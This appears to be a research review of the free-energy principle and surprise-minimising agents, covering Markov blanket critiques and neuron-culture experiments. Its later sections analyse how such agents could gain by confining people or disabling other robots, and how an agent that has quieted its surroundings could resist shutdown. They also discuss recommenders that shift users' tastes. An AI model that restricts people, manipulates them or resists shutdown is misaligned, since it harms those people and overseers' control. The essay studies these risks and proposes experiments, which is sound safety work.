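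Sajid and colleagues built an agent, Pepper, that came to prefer the outcomes it had met most often. In an environment with more obstacles than goals, it learned to seek out obstacles. Junker and colleagues compare it to a diner who happens to order spaghetti slightly more often than other dishes, concludes that he must like it, and eats it for the rest of his life, whereas a real diner can tell after one bite whether he likes a dish. An agent that learns its preferences from the same evidence as its beliefs ends up liking whatever it is used to. To avoid this, it needs some other source of value, but then the theory loses the simplicity that made it attractive.

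An online essay, *The Way You Go Depends A Good Deal On Where You Want To Get*, tries to solve the dark-room problem differently. It argues that an action minimises free energy now, so how predictable the room will be later is irrelevant. On this account, an agent choosing between a dark room and a room with unknown food picks the food because that is the less surprising action. But it is less surprising only because the essay gives the agent a prior that favours food, on the grounds that the agent likes food.

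### An agent that begins without preferences

Friston's reply doesn't work for SMiRL, because a SMiRL agent has no prior expectation of light for the dark room to violate. Its density is initially based only on the opening state. Under the add-one rule, an agent that starts in the dark and stays there for 100 steps accumulates 4.6 nats of surprise. If it switches on a light at the second step and leaves it on, the total is 9.2 nats, so it does better in the dark. SMiRL agents stood still in a static maze and hid in the empty half of TwoRoom. Berseth and colleagues rely on an unstable environment to prevent this, so their answer to the objection fails wherever the agent can reach a stable area.

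SMiRL handles Klein's hunger example better than a more sophisticated predictor would. Its density records how often states occur but not their order, so it cannot learn to expect a steady rise. If the density is a bell curve, a hunger signal that climbs by the same amount at every step always lies about 1.7 standard deviations above its past average. That adds about 1.5 nats of surprise each time, and the widening of the curve adds more. Eating would bring the signal back to familiar values. But this works only if the agent started out well fed. An agent that started out hungry, with a steady signal, would have a reason to stay hungry.

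Friston's reply applies again if we seed the density by giving the same agent a history of 20 lit steps before it wakes in the dark. Staying there for 100 steps now produces 53.5 nats of surprise, while switching on the light at the second step produces only 6.5. The agent leaves the dark because, as Friston argues, darkness is improbable for the kind of agent it is.

The seeded preference also has the weakness that Klein describes. If somebody disables the switch for more than 20 steps, dark states outnumber lit ones in the agent's history, and the agent leaves the light off when the switch works again. To prevent this, a designer would have to exempt the seeded states from updating and give them enough weight to outweigh any period of darkness. The density would then behave much like the fixed prior of an active inference agent, and the preference would be one the designer chose.

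### What each side would have to show

Van de Cruys and colleagues say that once a theorist has specified an organism, its niche and its initial expectations, everything the organism does must follow from minimising long-term prediction error. To meet their own standard, they would have to fix the expectations, their precision and the time horizon from evidence other than the behaviour they want to explain, and then predict when a person leaves the Homeostatic Room. They would also need a rule for precision that separates a hunger striker's resolve from a pessimist's forecast without mentioning what either of them wants.

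The reply that curiosity would draw an agent out of the dark room depends on which formula the agent minimises. Seth and colleagues say that experiments can tell the different versions of free energy apart. One such experiment could adapt the small dark room by offering a mildly comfortable subject a choice between staying put, trying an unfamiliar switch and watching a screen of known noise. A subject minimising expected free energy would favour only the switch, one minimising the divergence from a desired future would favour the switch and the screen equally, and one minimising the free energy of the future would favour neither. The experimenter would have to measure the subject's preferences separately, because a liking for light would produce some of the same choices.

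Critics who show that a theory can redescribe any behaviour haven't shown that it is false, and Van de Cruys and colleagues are right that "because she wanted to" is often no better as an explanation. Critics would have a stronger case if they found wants that change while every relevant prediction stays the same, or firm predictions that never become goals, and then showed that a model with separate values forecasts the subject's choices better than one with only predictions and precision.

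## Do living things minimise surprise?

Living things may minimise surprise even if predictions are a poor substitute for desires. People who say they do can mean three different things, and different evidence would count against each.

| Claim | What could count against it |
|---|---|
| We can describe anything that persists as if it minimised surprise | A flaw in the proof, or living things that don't meet its assumptions |
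| Brains compute something like variational free energy and change their connections to reduce it | A rival learning rule that predicts neural activity better |
| Unpredictable input alone can make neurons change their behaviour | An experiment that varies only predictability and finds no learning |

An experiment on neurons can't repair a faulty proof, and a sound proof can't settle what neurons compute.

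### What counts as a boundary

The proof concerns systems with a Markov blanket. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term in the 1980s for a set of variables that separates one part of a probability model from the rest. Once we know the state of the blanket, learning about the outside tells us nothing more about the inside:

p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) × p(outside | blanket)

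Friston divides a physical thing's Markov blanket into sensory states, which the outside influences, and active states, through which the inside influences the outside. Each state of the blanket corresponds to an average state of the inside and a range of probable states of the outside. By pairing the two, a theorist can treat the inside as if it held beliefs about the outside. If the system also keeps returning to the same states, it moves on average back towards probable, and therefore less surprising, states.

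A physical boundary is not automatically a Markov blanket. Suppose a lamp outside a closed box stays on or off for long periods and is equally likely to be in either state. A sensor in the wall reports the lamp's state correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors at each step, and a memory inside the box stores the previous report. The lamp affects the memory only through the sensor. If the sensor now reports "on", the probability that the lamp is on is 0.80. If the memory also holds "on", that probability rises to 0.94, and if it holds "off", it falls to 0.50. The memory therefore carries information about the lamp that the sensor's current state lacks, so the boundary is not a Markov blanket. An animal with any memory could violate the condition in the same way.

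Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, looked for this kind of failure in some of the simplest systems the principle should cover, those described by linear equations with random noise and weak links between the parts. They found that the principle's conditions held only in a narrow range of cases. In those cases the inside and outside affect each other in much the same way, which is unusual for a living thing. They also object to a step in the proof that replaces the average of many possible motions with the motion of the average state. These are the same only if the system's past interactions no longer matter.

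Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) had already examined the original proof in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*. They found that different papers use non-equivalent definitions of Markov blankets, and that a crucial rewriting of the equations of motion needs previously unstated assumptions. They also gave counterexamples to the central result as Friston first wrote it. They concluded that the step from "this system has a blanket" to "this system performs inference" lacked a sufficient justification, but not that the general idea was worthless.

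Defenders have conceded some of this. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, accepts that two of Aguilera and colleagues' main derivations are largely correct and that the usual version of the principle doesn't suit certain simple systems. He conjectures that a version based on whole paths through time, instead of states at one moment, would restore the principle's explanatory power. That version would help with the box, because anyone with the full record of sensor reports learns nothing more from the memory. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, concede less, arguing that Aguilera and colleagues misread how surprise and free energy relate, particularly where each reaches its minimum.

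The broader claim that living things minimise surprise is still a conjecture. For now, it is defensible only for things that persist and also meet some fairly demanding conditions, and someone would have to check whether a given animal meets them.

### Whose model is it?

Even a perfect proof would leave open what a Markov blanket is. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg and colleagues (2022) distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are a tool for calculating with a model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries between an agent and its world. They argue that the literature conflates the two. A meteorologist can draw a Markov blanket around a storm in a computer model, but that doesn't show that the storm performs inference. To say that an organism does, a theorist needs further philosophical premises, which the mathematics doesn't provide.

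In *Living models or life modelled?*, van Es (2020) similarly distinguishes models that scientists use from models that organisms use, and argues that those in the free-energy principle are the scientists' models. Gomez-Marin makes the point more bluntly, writing that "Life can't live in a map" in *Making life & mind as clear as possible, but not clearer*, a commentary on Bruineberg and colleagues.

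Friston, in *The Physics of 'As If'*, answers that the founding papers are full of phrases such as "as if" and "appears to". Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, go further and call the accusation a fallacy. On their account, the principle is openly a map, which scientists can use to model a system as something that models its surroundings. They argue that using it doesn't require confusing the map with the territory.

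This position is consistent, but it makes the claim much weaker. If organisms only behave as if they minimised surprise, the principle is no evidence that any of them has low surprise as a goal.

### A principle that observation can't refute

*The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* compares the principle with Hamilton's principle of least action in physics. A physicist can use least action to simulate the path of a particular ball, but it doesn't tell anybody how to throw one. No observation could refute either principle as mathematics. But a model built from either can be wrong about the thing it describes, and the free-energy principle may be falsifiable to that extent.

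Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who studies the brain's algorithms and AI safety, accepts the comparison with mathematics and asks what the principle is useful for. In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023), he points out that anything derived from it can also be derived from its premises, which are roughly that an organism holds together and keeps its condition stable. Some tautologies are still useful, such as Noether's theorem, which links symmetries in physics to conserved quantities. A physicist who tried to avoid that theorem would end up proving it again. Byrnes says that every concrete claim he has seen about how the brain works was easier to discuss without the free-energy principle.

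Byrnes uses a thermostat as his test case. We can describe it as a feedback controller, or as a device that "predicts" a constant temperature and makes the prediction come true. Suppose its spring sticks, or two thermostats share one heater that runs only when both call for heat. Byrnes bets that people who think in terms of feedback will easily work out what happens, and that people who think in terms of prediction will struggle. He also objects that this use of "predict" hides the difference between a thermostat and a weather-forecasting computer, which produces an explicit forecast.

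He has a more technical objection to treating perception and action as one process. After a failed prediction, the brain can correct its model directly because it observes what it should have predicted, but after a failed action it doesn't observe which action would have worked. The brain therefore needs at least partly different algorithms for perception and action, even if one equation covers both.

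The post drew several replies. *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* argues that none of his arguments is both valid and strong. In the comments, Jeff Beck argues that the aim is to define an agent, not to build a better one. He compares this to set theory, where everybody thought they knew what a set was until attempts to define it formally exposed a contradiction. Byrnes answers that a definition of "agent" wouldn't explain how a brain works. Another defender accepts that under the principle even a rock would "learn", because its temperature counts as an inference about the surrounding temperature. Like Da Costa and colleagues, this defender places the testable claims in active inference.

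Beck's defence is reasonable for a project in the philosophy of physics, but a principle that covers rocks can't explain why a lizard moves into the sun. In Byrnes's example, the lizard learns from a reward for warmth when it is cold and for coolness when it is hot, and that description alone is enough to predict what it will do.

### Predicting what neurons will learn

In *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks* (2023), Isomura, Kotani and colleagues tested the kind of specific claim Byrnes asks for. They grew brain cells from rat embryos in dishes with 64 electrodes each and stimulated them with a mixture of two hidden signals, each randomly on or off at every one-second step. Half of the 32 stimulating electrodes had a 75% chance of copying signal 1 and otherwise copied signal 2, while the other half did the reverse. Separating the signals is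 like telling two voices apart in a noisy room. Each culture received the same 256-step sequence 100 times.

Some groups of neurons came to respond mainly to signal 1 and others to signal 2, although the signals were not labelled. A drug that blocks a receptor involved in synaptic change weakened the effect.

To connect this with free energy, Isomura and colleagues modelled the culture as a network with two units. The activity x of each unit changes until

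ln [x / (1 − x)] = Wo + h

where o is the pattern of pulses, W the strengths of the connections and h a firing threshold. This has the form of Bayes' rule in log odds, with evidence from the electrodes added to a starting bias. Activity then plays the part of a belief that a signal is on, connection strengths record how the signals mix, and the threshold contains the prior probability that a signal is on. The quantity that the network's activity and learning reduce has the same mathematical form as variational free energy, apart from terms that become negligible over time.

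Interpreting the threshold as a prior led to a test with drugs. In simulations, changing the prior from its correct value of 0.5 to 0.2 or 0.8 disrupted learning. In the dish, learning was also disrupted by diazepam, which makes neurons less excitable, and by bicuculline, which makes them more excitable. This fits the theory, but under many other theories a sedated or overexcited network would also learn badly.

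As a harder test, Isomura and colleagues fitted the model to the first 10 sessions and predicted the other 90. Across 30 experiments, the error in the predicted connection strengths stayed below 4%, and the model predicted more than 80% of the responses in the final session. The 4% is a ratio of squares, so the predicted strengths could be off by up to a fifth of their overall size. The researchers estimated the "observed" strengths by fitting the same network model to the recordings, not by measuring synapses.

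They acknowledge that matching neurons to Bayesian quantities would prove little on its own, because the principle can arguably describe any data. But their forecast could have failed, and it was correct. The review *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* calls the study the most direct evidence yet that such cultures perform variational inference.

Byrnes's objection still has some force here. Because the two cost functions match, a neuroscientist could make the same forecast from the network equations and their learning rule without mentioning free energy. Isomura and colleagues reply, in effect, that the theory identifies the right rule. Simpler rules that strengthen connections between neurons firing together correspond to inference with a biased prior and can't separate the signals. Fitting several rival rules to the first 10 sessions and comparing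 their forecasts for the remaining sessions would show how much the theory adds.

The cultures received the same pulses whatever they did, so the experiment tests perception and learning but not whether neurons act to make their input predictable.

### Pong in a dish

A team led from Cortical Labs, a company in Melbourne, connected cultures of mouse or human brain cells to a simplified game of Pong, in which a paddle has to intercept a moving ball (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022, *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world*). Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position to the cells in pulses. The site of the pulses indicated the ball's height, and their rate rose from 4 to 40 per second as the ball approached the paddle. Activity in one set of regions of the culture moved the paddle up, and activity in another moved it down.

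After a hit, all eight electrodes delivered the same brief burst. After a miss, the culture received pulses at random sites and times for four seconds. Then, after a pause, the ball restarted in a random direction. If each of the roughly 20 pulses went to a random electrode, their sites alone would carry about 42 nats of surprise, while a familiar burst carries almost none. Kagan and colleagues predicted that the neurons would learn to hit the ball because hitting it avoided unpredictable input.

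The researchers compared the first 5 minutes of each 20-minute session with the last 15, using 101 sessions from 9 mouse cultures and 138 from 11 human ones. The controls were dishes without cells, cultures that moved the paddle but received no stimulation, and a simulated paddle driven by noise. Only the playing cultures improved, and in the last 15 minutes both the mouse and human cultures had longer rallies than every control group. The t statistics for the improvement were 6.15 for mouse cells and 10.44 for human cells. Dividing these by the square root of the number of sessions gives average gains of about 0.6 and 0.9 standard deviations of the within-session change, which are medium to large effects.

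The evidence is less certain than the tiny p-values suggest. Kagan and colleagues appear to have treated the 239 sessions as independent, although they came from only 20 cultures. The human cultures also began with shorter rallies than the empty dishes, so part of their large gain was recovery from a bad start. The researchers did not randomise the experiments, and they found no robust learning from one day to the next.

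A second experiment, with 486 sessions, changed the feedback:

| Condition | After a hit | After a miss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | Regular burst | Random pulses, then a random restart | Rallies grew longer |
| Silent | No burst | No stimulation for the same time, then a random restart | No significant growth, but longer rallies than with no feedback in the last 15 minutes |
| No feedback | No burst | The ball bounces off the back wall and play continues | No significant growth |

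These results show that feedback matters, but they don't isolate the effect of unpredictability. The pulses after a miss were twice as strong as those after a hit (150 millivolts against 75), came at 5 per second instead of 100, and continued for 4 seconds instead of a tenth of a second. Kagan and colleagues expected the higher voltage to make neurons fire whatever state they were in, disrupting the culture more. The neurons might therefore have changed their activity because of the stimulation's voltage or rhythm rather than its unpredictability. According to *Opportunities and Challenges of Brain-on-a-Chip Interfaces*, earlier researchers had trained cultures to steer a drawing arm and a simulated aircraft by adjusting the stimulation to the performance, so electrical feedback can shape behaviour in more than one way.

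The silent condition rules out strong pulses as the only cause of better play, but it also poses a problem for the theory, because four seconds of silence are easy to predict. Kagan and colleagues suggest that the random restart supplied the surprise. But they used the entropy of the cultures' firing as a stand-in for surprise, and after they adjusted for the number of spikes, it rose higher after silence than after random pulses. They describe the results as supportive but "not conclusive".

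A cleaner experiment would deliver pulses of the same number, voltage, rate and duration after hits and misses, and vary only whether the pattern repeats. If the cultures stopped improving, something other than unpredictability had trained them. That result would not refute Friston's wider theory, because a defender could say that neurons expect irregular stimulation.

### The dispute over sentience, and later work

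The published criticism concentrated instead on the claim that a single layer of neurons had displayed "intelligent and sentient behavior". *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023) challenged that claim and defended the scientific community's negative reaction to the original article as legitimate. Many of the 30 researchers who wrote it were neuroscientists who study animal behaviour.

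Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023), in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, replied that they had used "sentience" as a technical term for responsiveness to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. They said they had meant to give the word a more modest meaning, not to oversell the result. They conceded that their introduction had omitted relevant earlier work, and proposed that future papers include glossaries. A glossary would help, but most readers of a headline about sentient neurons will think of feelings. The dispute over the word also doesn't settle whether unpredictability caused the learning.

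Later studies have mostly addressed other questions. Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, compared recordings from the Pong system with three reinforcement-learning programs. After about 70 rallies, roughly what a culture plays in 20 minutes, the cultures averaged longer rallies than the programs, but the programs overtook them when given tens of thousands of rallies. This study also came from Cortical Labs and used the same feedback, so it does not independently replicate the earlier work or test the role of predictability. *Graph-based representation learning of neuronal dynamics and behavior* searches 437 sessions from the same system for activity that distinguishes successful from unsuccessful learning. The review *Neuromorphic Devices and Computing for Sensing, Memory, and Control* still lists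 measurable learning and reproducible findings among the things that computing with living neurons has yet to achieve.

### Using surprise as a design goal

An engineer can reward an agent for low surprise whether or not living things pursue it. A SMiRL agent calculates surprise explicitly, so the question of whether it only behaves "as if" it had this objective doesn't arise. Its mathematics doesn't involve Markov blankets, so criticisms of them don't apply to it.

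Even if all living things minimise surprise, engineers can't conclude that an agent built to do so will be capable. If the free-energy principle describes whatever persists, it describes an agent that hides in an empty room as well as one that builds a shelter, so it can't help a designer build one rather than the other.

Isomura and colleagues' forecasts give some support to free energy as a rule for learning to perceive, but the Pong experiment bears more directly on agents that act. If a better-controlled version confirms it, engineers will know that unpredictability can train living tissue within minutes, without a separate reward signal. They will still have to choose which outcomes to make unpredictable, as Kagan and colleagues did. If the random pulses had followed hits and the regular bursts had followed misses, the theory predicts that the neurons would have learned to miss the ball.

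## When the source of variation is a person or another agent

People cause much of the change around an agent in a home or an office, and they are hard to predict. An agent rewarded for predictable surroundings may therefore gain by restricting what people can do. Unlike the lamp, the butterflies and the Tetris pieces, people have interests that such restrictions can harm.

### What a person's choices cost the agent

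Suppose an agent shares a house with someone who chooses evenly among eight actions at each step. Even with an accurate model, the agent experiences ln 8, or 2.08 nats, of surprise per step. If it locks enough doors to leave the person only two actions, surprise falls to ln 2, or 0.69 nats, per step, which reduces the total over 1,000 steps by about 1,386 nats. For an agent that has to learn the frequencies with the add-one rule, the reduction is almost as large, at 1,368 nats. If the unfamiliar experience of locking the doors added 50 nats of surprise, the reduction would offset it in under 40 steps.

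A SMiRL agent would have a motive to confine even a person with a fixed routine. If someone did the same eight things in the same order every day, an agent that had learned the sequence would not be surprised by any of them. But SMiRL's density ignores order, so it would still give each action a surprise of 2.08 nats.

Rhinehart and colleagues warn of this in their discussion of IC2, the agent that learned to freeze particles and shoot monsters. They write that if several robots with this kind of reward shared an environment, each would probably learn to trap or disable the others to remove its uncertainty about them. Without safeguards, an agent among living things might learn to trap or destroy them, unless it estimated that cooperating would better avoid future uncertainty. They suggest research into exactly where such agents are undesirable. Their warning is a prediction based on the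 agent's objective, since none of their experiments included people.

### When restriction doesn't pay

The incentive disappears if the agent's reward doesn't take the person into account. A humanoid scored only on its own joints and limbs has no incentive to respond to what somebody across the room is doing, unless that person might bump into it.

Avoiding the person may also reduce surprise more than restricting them. An agent scored on its camera images can go into an empty room and shut the door, which removes all 2.08 nats of surprise per step, whereas restricting the person to two actions removes only 1.39. Hiding was a failure in the IC2 experiments, but it may be safer around people. An agent with the niche-creation reward can't escape this way, because a person moving about next door still makes its beliefs more uncertain. That reward stops the agent from hiding in a dark room, but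 it also gives the agent more reason to restrict what people do.

People sometimes reduce variation from other sources. Suppose the person in the house also repairs four lamps that would otherwise flicker at random. Without repairs, the lamps would add 2.77 nats per step, twice what the agent avoids by restricting the person. The agent should then let the person make repairs, but it still gains by preventing everything else. If mending lamps is one of the two actions it permits, the agent gets both steady lamps and a predictable person. Being useful to such an agent therefore protects a person's life and health more than their freedom.

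If the person truthfully announces each action in advance, the agent can predict the action perfectly, but the announcement itself carries 2.08 nats of surprise. The total surprise is therefore the same unless the reward leaves out what the person says.

### Unusual states and faulty rewards

The same objective might also make agents safer. Berseth and colleagues suggest that penalising unusual behaviour could reduce the harm from a misspecified reward, meaning one that fails to capture what its designer intended. An agent usually has to do something odd to exploit a loophole in the reward, and a surprise penalty discourages that. They propose this as future work and have not tested it.

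How well the penalty works depends on whether the density keeps learning. Suppose an agent has behaved normally for 1,000 steps and then finds a loophole worth 2 extra points per step. With the add-one rule and a SMiRL weight of 1, the penalty for first using the loophole is 6.9 nats, far more than the gain. But each use makes the next less surprising. After 100 uses the penalty has fallen to 2.4 nats, and if the agent can continue for about 450 steps, its total gain exceeds its total penalty. A density that adapts to the agent's behaviour therefore guards against brief exploits better than lasting ones.

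A designer could freeze the density after the normal steps, so that using the loophole would incur a penalty of 6.9 nats every time. A frozen density would also penalise behaviour that is unusual for a good reason, such as breaking a window during a fire. And if the density covers people's behaviour as well as the agent's, the agent again has an incentive to restrict them. Limiting the density to the agent's own behaviour would avoid this direct incentive, although an agent that has to react to people might still behave more regularly if they did.

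Familiar states are safe only if the states used to fit the density were safe. A person who has fallen and can't get up is easier to predict than one who is walking around. If a care robot has watched the person walk for months, it will find the fall surprising and so have a reason to help them up. But a SMiRL robot that starts its episode after the fall has a reason to leave them on the floor.

### What the agent observes after shutdown

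Whether a surprise minimiser resists being switched off depends on how its designer scores the time afterwards. If shutdown ends the episode and every step has positive surprise, the agent scores better by being switched off, as did the agents that learned to end their games early. If the rewards are positive, as they can be with bell curves, the agent scores worse by being switched off. The designer's choice of units can change the sign of these rewards, and so can determine whether the agent accepts shutdown.

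Suppose instead that the episode continues and the agent's record fills with blank readings. The agent uses the add-one rule to estimate a density over nine outcomes, the eight actions and "blank". After 80 steps, somebody offers to switch the agent off for the next 80.

| What the agent has observed so far | Surprise over the next 80 steps if left on (nats) | If switched off (nats) |
|---|---|---|
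| A person choosing evenly among eight actions | 169 | 113 |
| The same action at every step | 5 | 113 |

The agent with the unpredictable person gains by being switched off, but the agent that has already made its surroundings quiet has a strong reason to resist shutdown. An agent scored on the state of the world may have a further reason to stay on if disorder would return without it.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a machine that aims to satisfy human preferences but is uncertain what they are. Such a machine has a non-negative incentive to let people switch it off, because their decision to do so is evidence that it was about to do something they didn't want. A SMiRL agent has no such uncertainty. Its objective is fixed, and a person's reasons for wanting to switch it off don't affect its reward.

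### Learners that change their own data

The closest experimental evidence comes from programs that predict people or choose what to show them. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners whose behaviour changes the data they later receive. A system that predicts clicks, for example, can become more accurate by modelling its users better or by changing them so that they are easier to predict.

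They call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve performance, revealed if the learning algorithm would learn that behaviour with enough training, and pursued if the learner actually does it.

In one of their tests, a program predicts two random numbers that both average zero. If its predictions didn't affect the numbers, the best prediction for each would be zero. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying at the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now, but removes the error due to the other number's variance at the next step.

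Ordinary learning algorithms almost never exploited this. But Krueger and colleagues also used population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that happened to reduce the variance scored better and were copied, so large populations often failed the test. Setting an agent to value only its immediate reward isn't a reliable defence either. In a second test, a standard algorithm set up this way still chose the action that brought reward later about 80 to 90% of the time in three runs out of five.

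They then simulated a news service in which showing an article raised users' interest in its topic, and users who disliked the articles gradually left. Population-based training made predictions more accurate, but it also changed users' interests faster and by more. As a remedy, they moved learners between copies of the environment so that none benefited from its own interference. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the news service.

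SMiRL doesn't need population-based training to reveal an incentive to restrict a person. It adds up reward over an episode and trains the agent to accept surprise now in exchange for less later, so any benefit from restricting a person within the episode counts directly towards the agent's score.

### Do recommender systems make people predictable?

Russell claims that this already happens on social media, where algorithms that choose content to get more clicks learn to manipulate people into clicking more predictably. The evidence he cites is a 2019 *Wired* article that he co-wrote. The forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing* accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do this, but doubts that those in use at the time did. It argues that any gain from changing people would probably be small compared with the gain from showing them what they already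 like. Introducing somebody to a new channel can also make their clicks more predictable without changing what they want.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use causal models to analyse how a recommender might change its users' tastes to increase engagement, which they call "user tampering". Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested for this with simulated users whose tastes shifted in response to what they saw. Users with certain tastes chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement pushed users towards one such set of tastes, and one trained to maximise only immediate engagement did so less.

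The long-term recommender scored 7.49 for engagement, against 5.71 for the short-sighted one. However, its choices scored −0.08 when judged by users' initial tastes, against 1.99 for the short-sighted one. Carroll and colleagues then penalised the long-term recommender for moving users away from their initial tastes or from the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. Its engagement score fell to 5.28, but its score by users' initial tastes rose to 6.21. The experiment shows that a recommender can learn to shift users' tastes to increase engagement, and that a penalty can discourage this. Carroll and colleagues built the incentive into the simulation, and they state that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation occurs in practice.

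Studies of real users have come closer to answering the question but haven't settled it. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023) examined Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018 and measured how much rating activity a user went through between unusually high and unusually low interest in a category. This "barrier to exit" grew over time among 50,626 users, which fits the theory that Amazon made tastes harder to change. But the measure can be calculated only for users whose tastes changed, so it leaves out anyone whose tastes stayed fixed. It also relies on ratings alone, and the study had no comparison group without recommendations.

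*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) reports a randomised experiment on Spotify in which the control group also received podcast recommendations. Personalised recommendations reduced the diversity of the podcasts each user listened to by 11.51%, while diversity across all users rose by 5.96%. Narrower individual listening would probably be easier for a personalised model to predict. However, the recommendations were meant only to increase listening, and showing people more of what they like would produce the same pattern without trying to make them predictable. *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) describes the evidence for these popular ideas about recommenders as mixed.

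### Using the person's expectations instead of the agent's

Some active-inference researchers want to make agents safe by having them minimise people's surprise instead of their own. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an agent should learn other people's models of the world, which in active inference contain their preferences. It defines a person's well-being as the log-probability of what happens under that person's own model, and harm as the negative of that quantity. An aligned agent is then one whose behaviour does not surprise the person. From these definitions, the paper sketches a mathematical version of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, in which agents act cautiously to avoid harming others. It presents the proposal as a roadmap rather than a tested system.

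This gives the agent a reason to keep a person warm and fed, since the person expects to be. Freedom is harder to capture. Return to the house, and suppose the person's model gives each of the eight actions a probability of one eighth:

| Situation | Person's average surprise (nats) | Divergence from the original expectations (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Free to choose all eight actions | 2.08 | 0 |
| Confined to two | 2.08 | 1.39 |
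| Confined to two and used to it | 0.69 | 1.39 |

Confinement doesn't change the person's surprise at first, because each of the two remaining actions was always as probable as the others. Once the person expects only those two, their surprise falls, and by this definition they are better off than when they were free. Confinement would count as a loss if the person also expected to be able to open the doors, but a prisoner can stop expecting that too.

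The last column is the risk term in expected free energy, which compares the whole distribution of outcomes with the preferred one. It detects the confinement as long as the agent keeps using the person's original expectations. But then the agent also resists changes the person would welcome, such as taking up a new hobby. Carroll and colleagues' penalty has the same problem, and they say they don't want a system that keeps people's preferences static. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the general point that whether a system satisfies people's expressed preferences doesn't show whether it respects their agency or shapes what they come to want.

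A designer could write the agent's preferences by hand instead. *Prior Preference Learning from Experts* (2021) observes that it is unclear how to set them, and that this is the same problem as designing a reward. It proposes learning them from expert demonstrations. Even then, as *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) points out, a person and a machine can have conflicting preferences because the machine has its own requirements, such as a vehicle's need to stay stable.

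### Several agents at once

If every robot in a building minimises surprise, they may become less likely to disable one another as they learn. Each has a reason to settle into a few habitual states, and a robot that stands still is already predictable, so its neighbours gain little by disabling it. The incentive to disable others should be strongest early in training, when all the robots behave almost at random, or where a robot has to keep moving to control some other disturbance.

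Predicting another agent well doesn't make an agent treat it well. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, had pairs of agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. In each round, both agents got 3 points if they cooperated and 1 if they both defected, while a lone defector got 5 and its partner nothing. Each agent scored its actions by

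G = (1 − λ) × G(self) + λ × G(other)

where λ is the weight it gave to the other agent's outcomes. With λ at zero, agents mostly defected, even when they learned to model their partner. Cooperation lasted only when both gave the other's outcomes enough weight. With these payoffs, an agent that looks one round ahead and expects its partner to cooperate should do the same only if λ is above 0.4. When one agent cared much more than the other, the less caring one exploited it.

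In these experiments, G was the negative of the expected payoff, with an added information term when agents learned about their partners, so the result concerns social preferences, not surprise minimisation. It does suggest that better prediction alone won't stop an agent from restricting people. To be considerate, the agent also needs a reason to value what happens to them.

### An experiment with simulated people

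No published experiment appears to have measured whether surprise-minimising agents restrict simulated people. A small first experiment could place an agent in a grid of rooms with a simulated resident who has eight activities in different places. The agent could lock doors, leave the room or turn away. The experimenters would train some agents with SMiRL's reward computed from camera images, others with the niche-creation and IC2 rewards computed from the agents' beliefs, and a control group with a reward unrelated to the resident.

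Experimenters should count how many activities remain open to the resident rather than rely on the entropy of the resident's behaviour, because a resident may freely choose a routine. They would also vary how regular that routine is, how much effort the locks take, whether the agent can get away from the resident, and whether the resident makes repairs that keep other things steady. In some runs the resident would have an off switch, and the experimenters would vary what the agent observes after it is used.

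If the reasoning above is right, we should expect agents scored on images to mostly leave the room, and niche-creation agents to lock the doors, leaving only the workshop open when repairs matter. A regular routine should protect the resident from agents that model sequences, but only if their reward uses those predictions. Rhinehart and colleagues' warning would need revising if niche-creation agents left the doors open even though they had learned to use the locks and locking took little effort.
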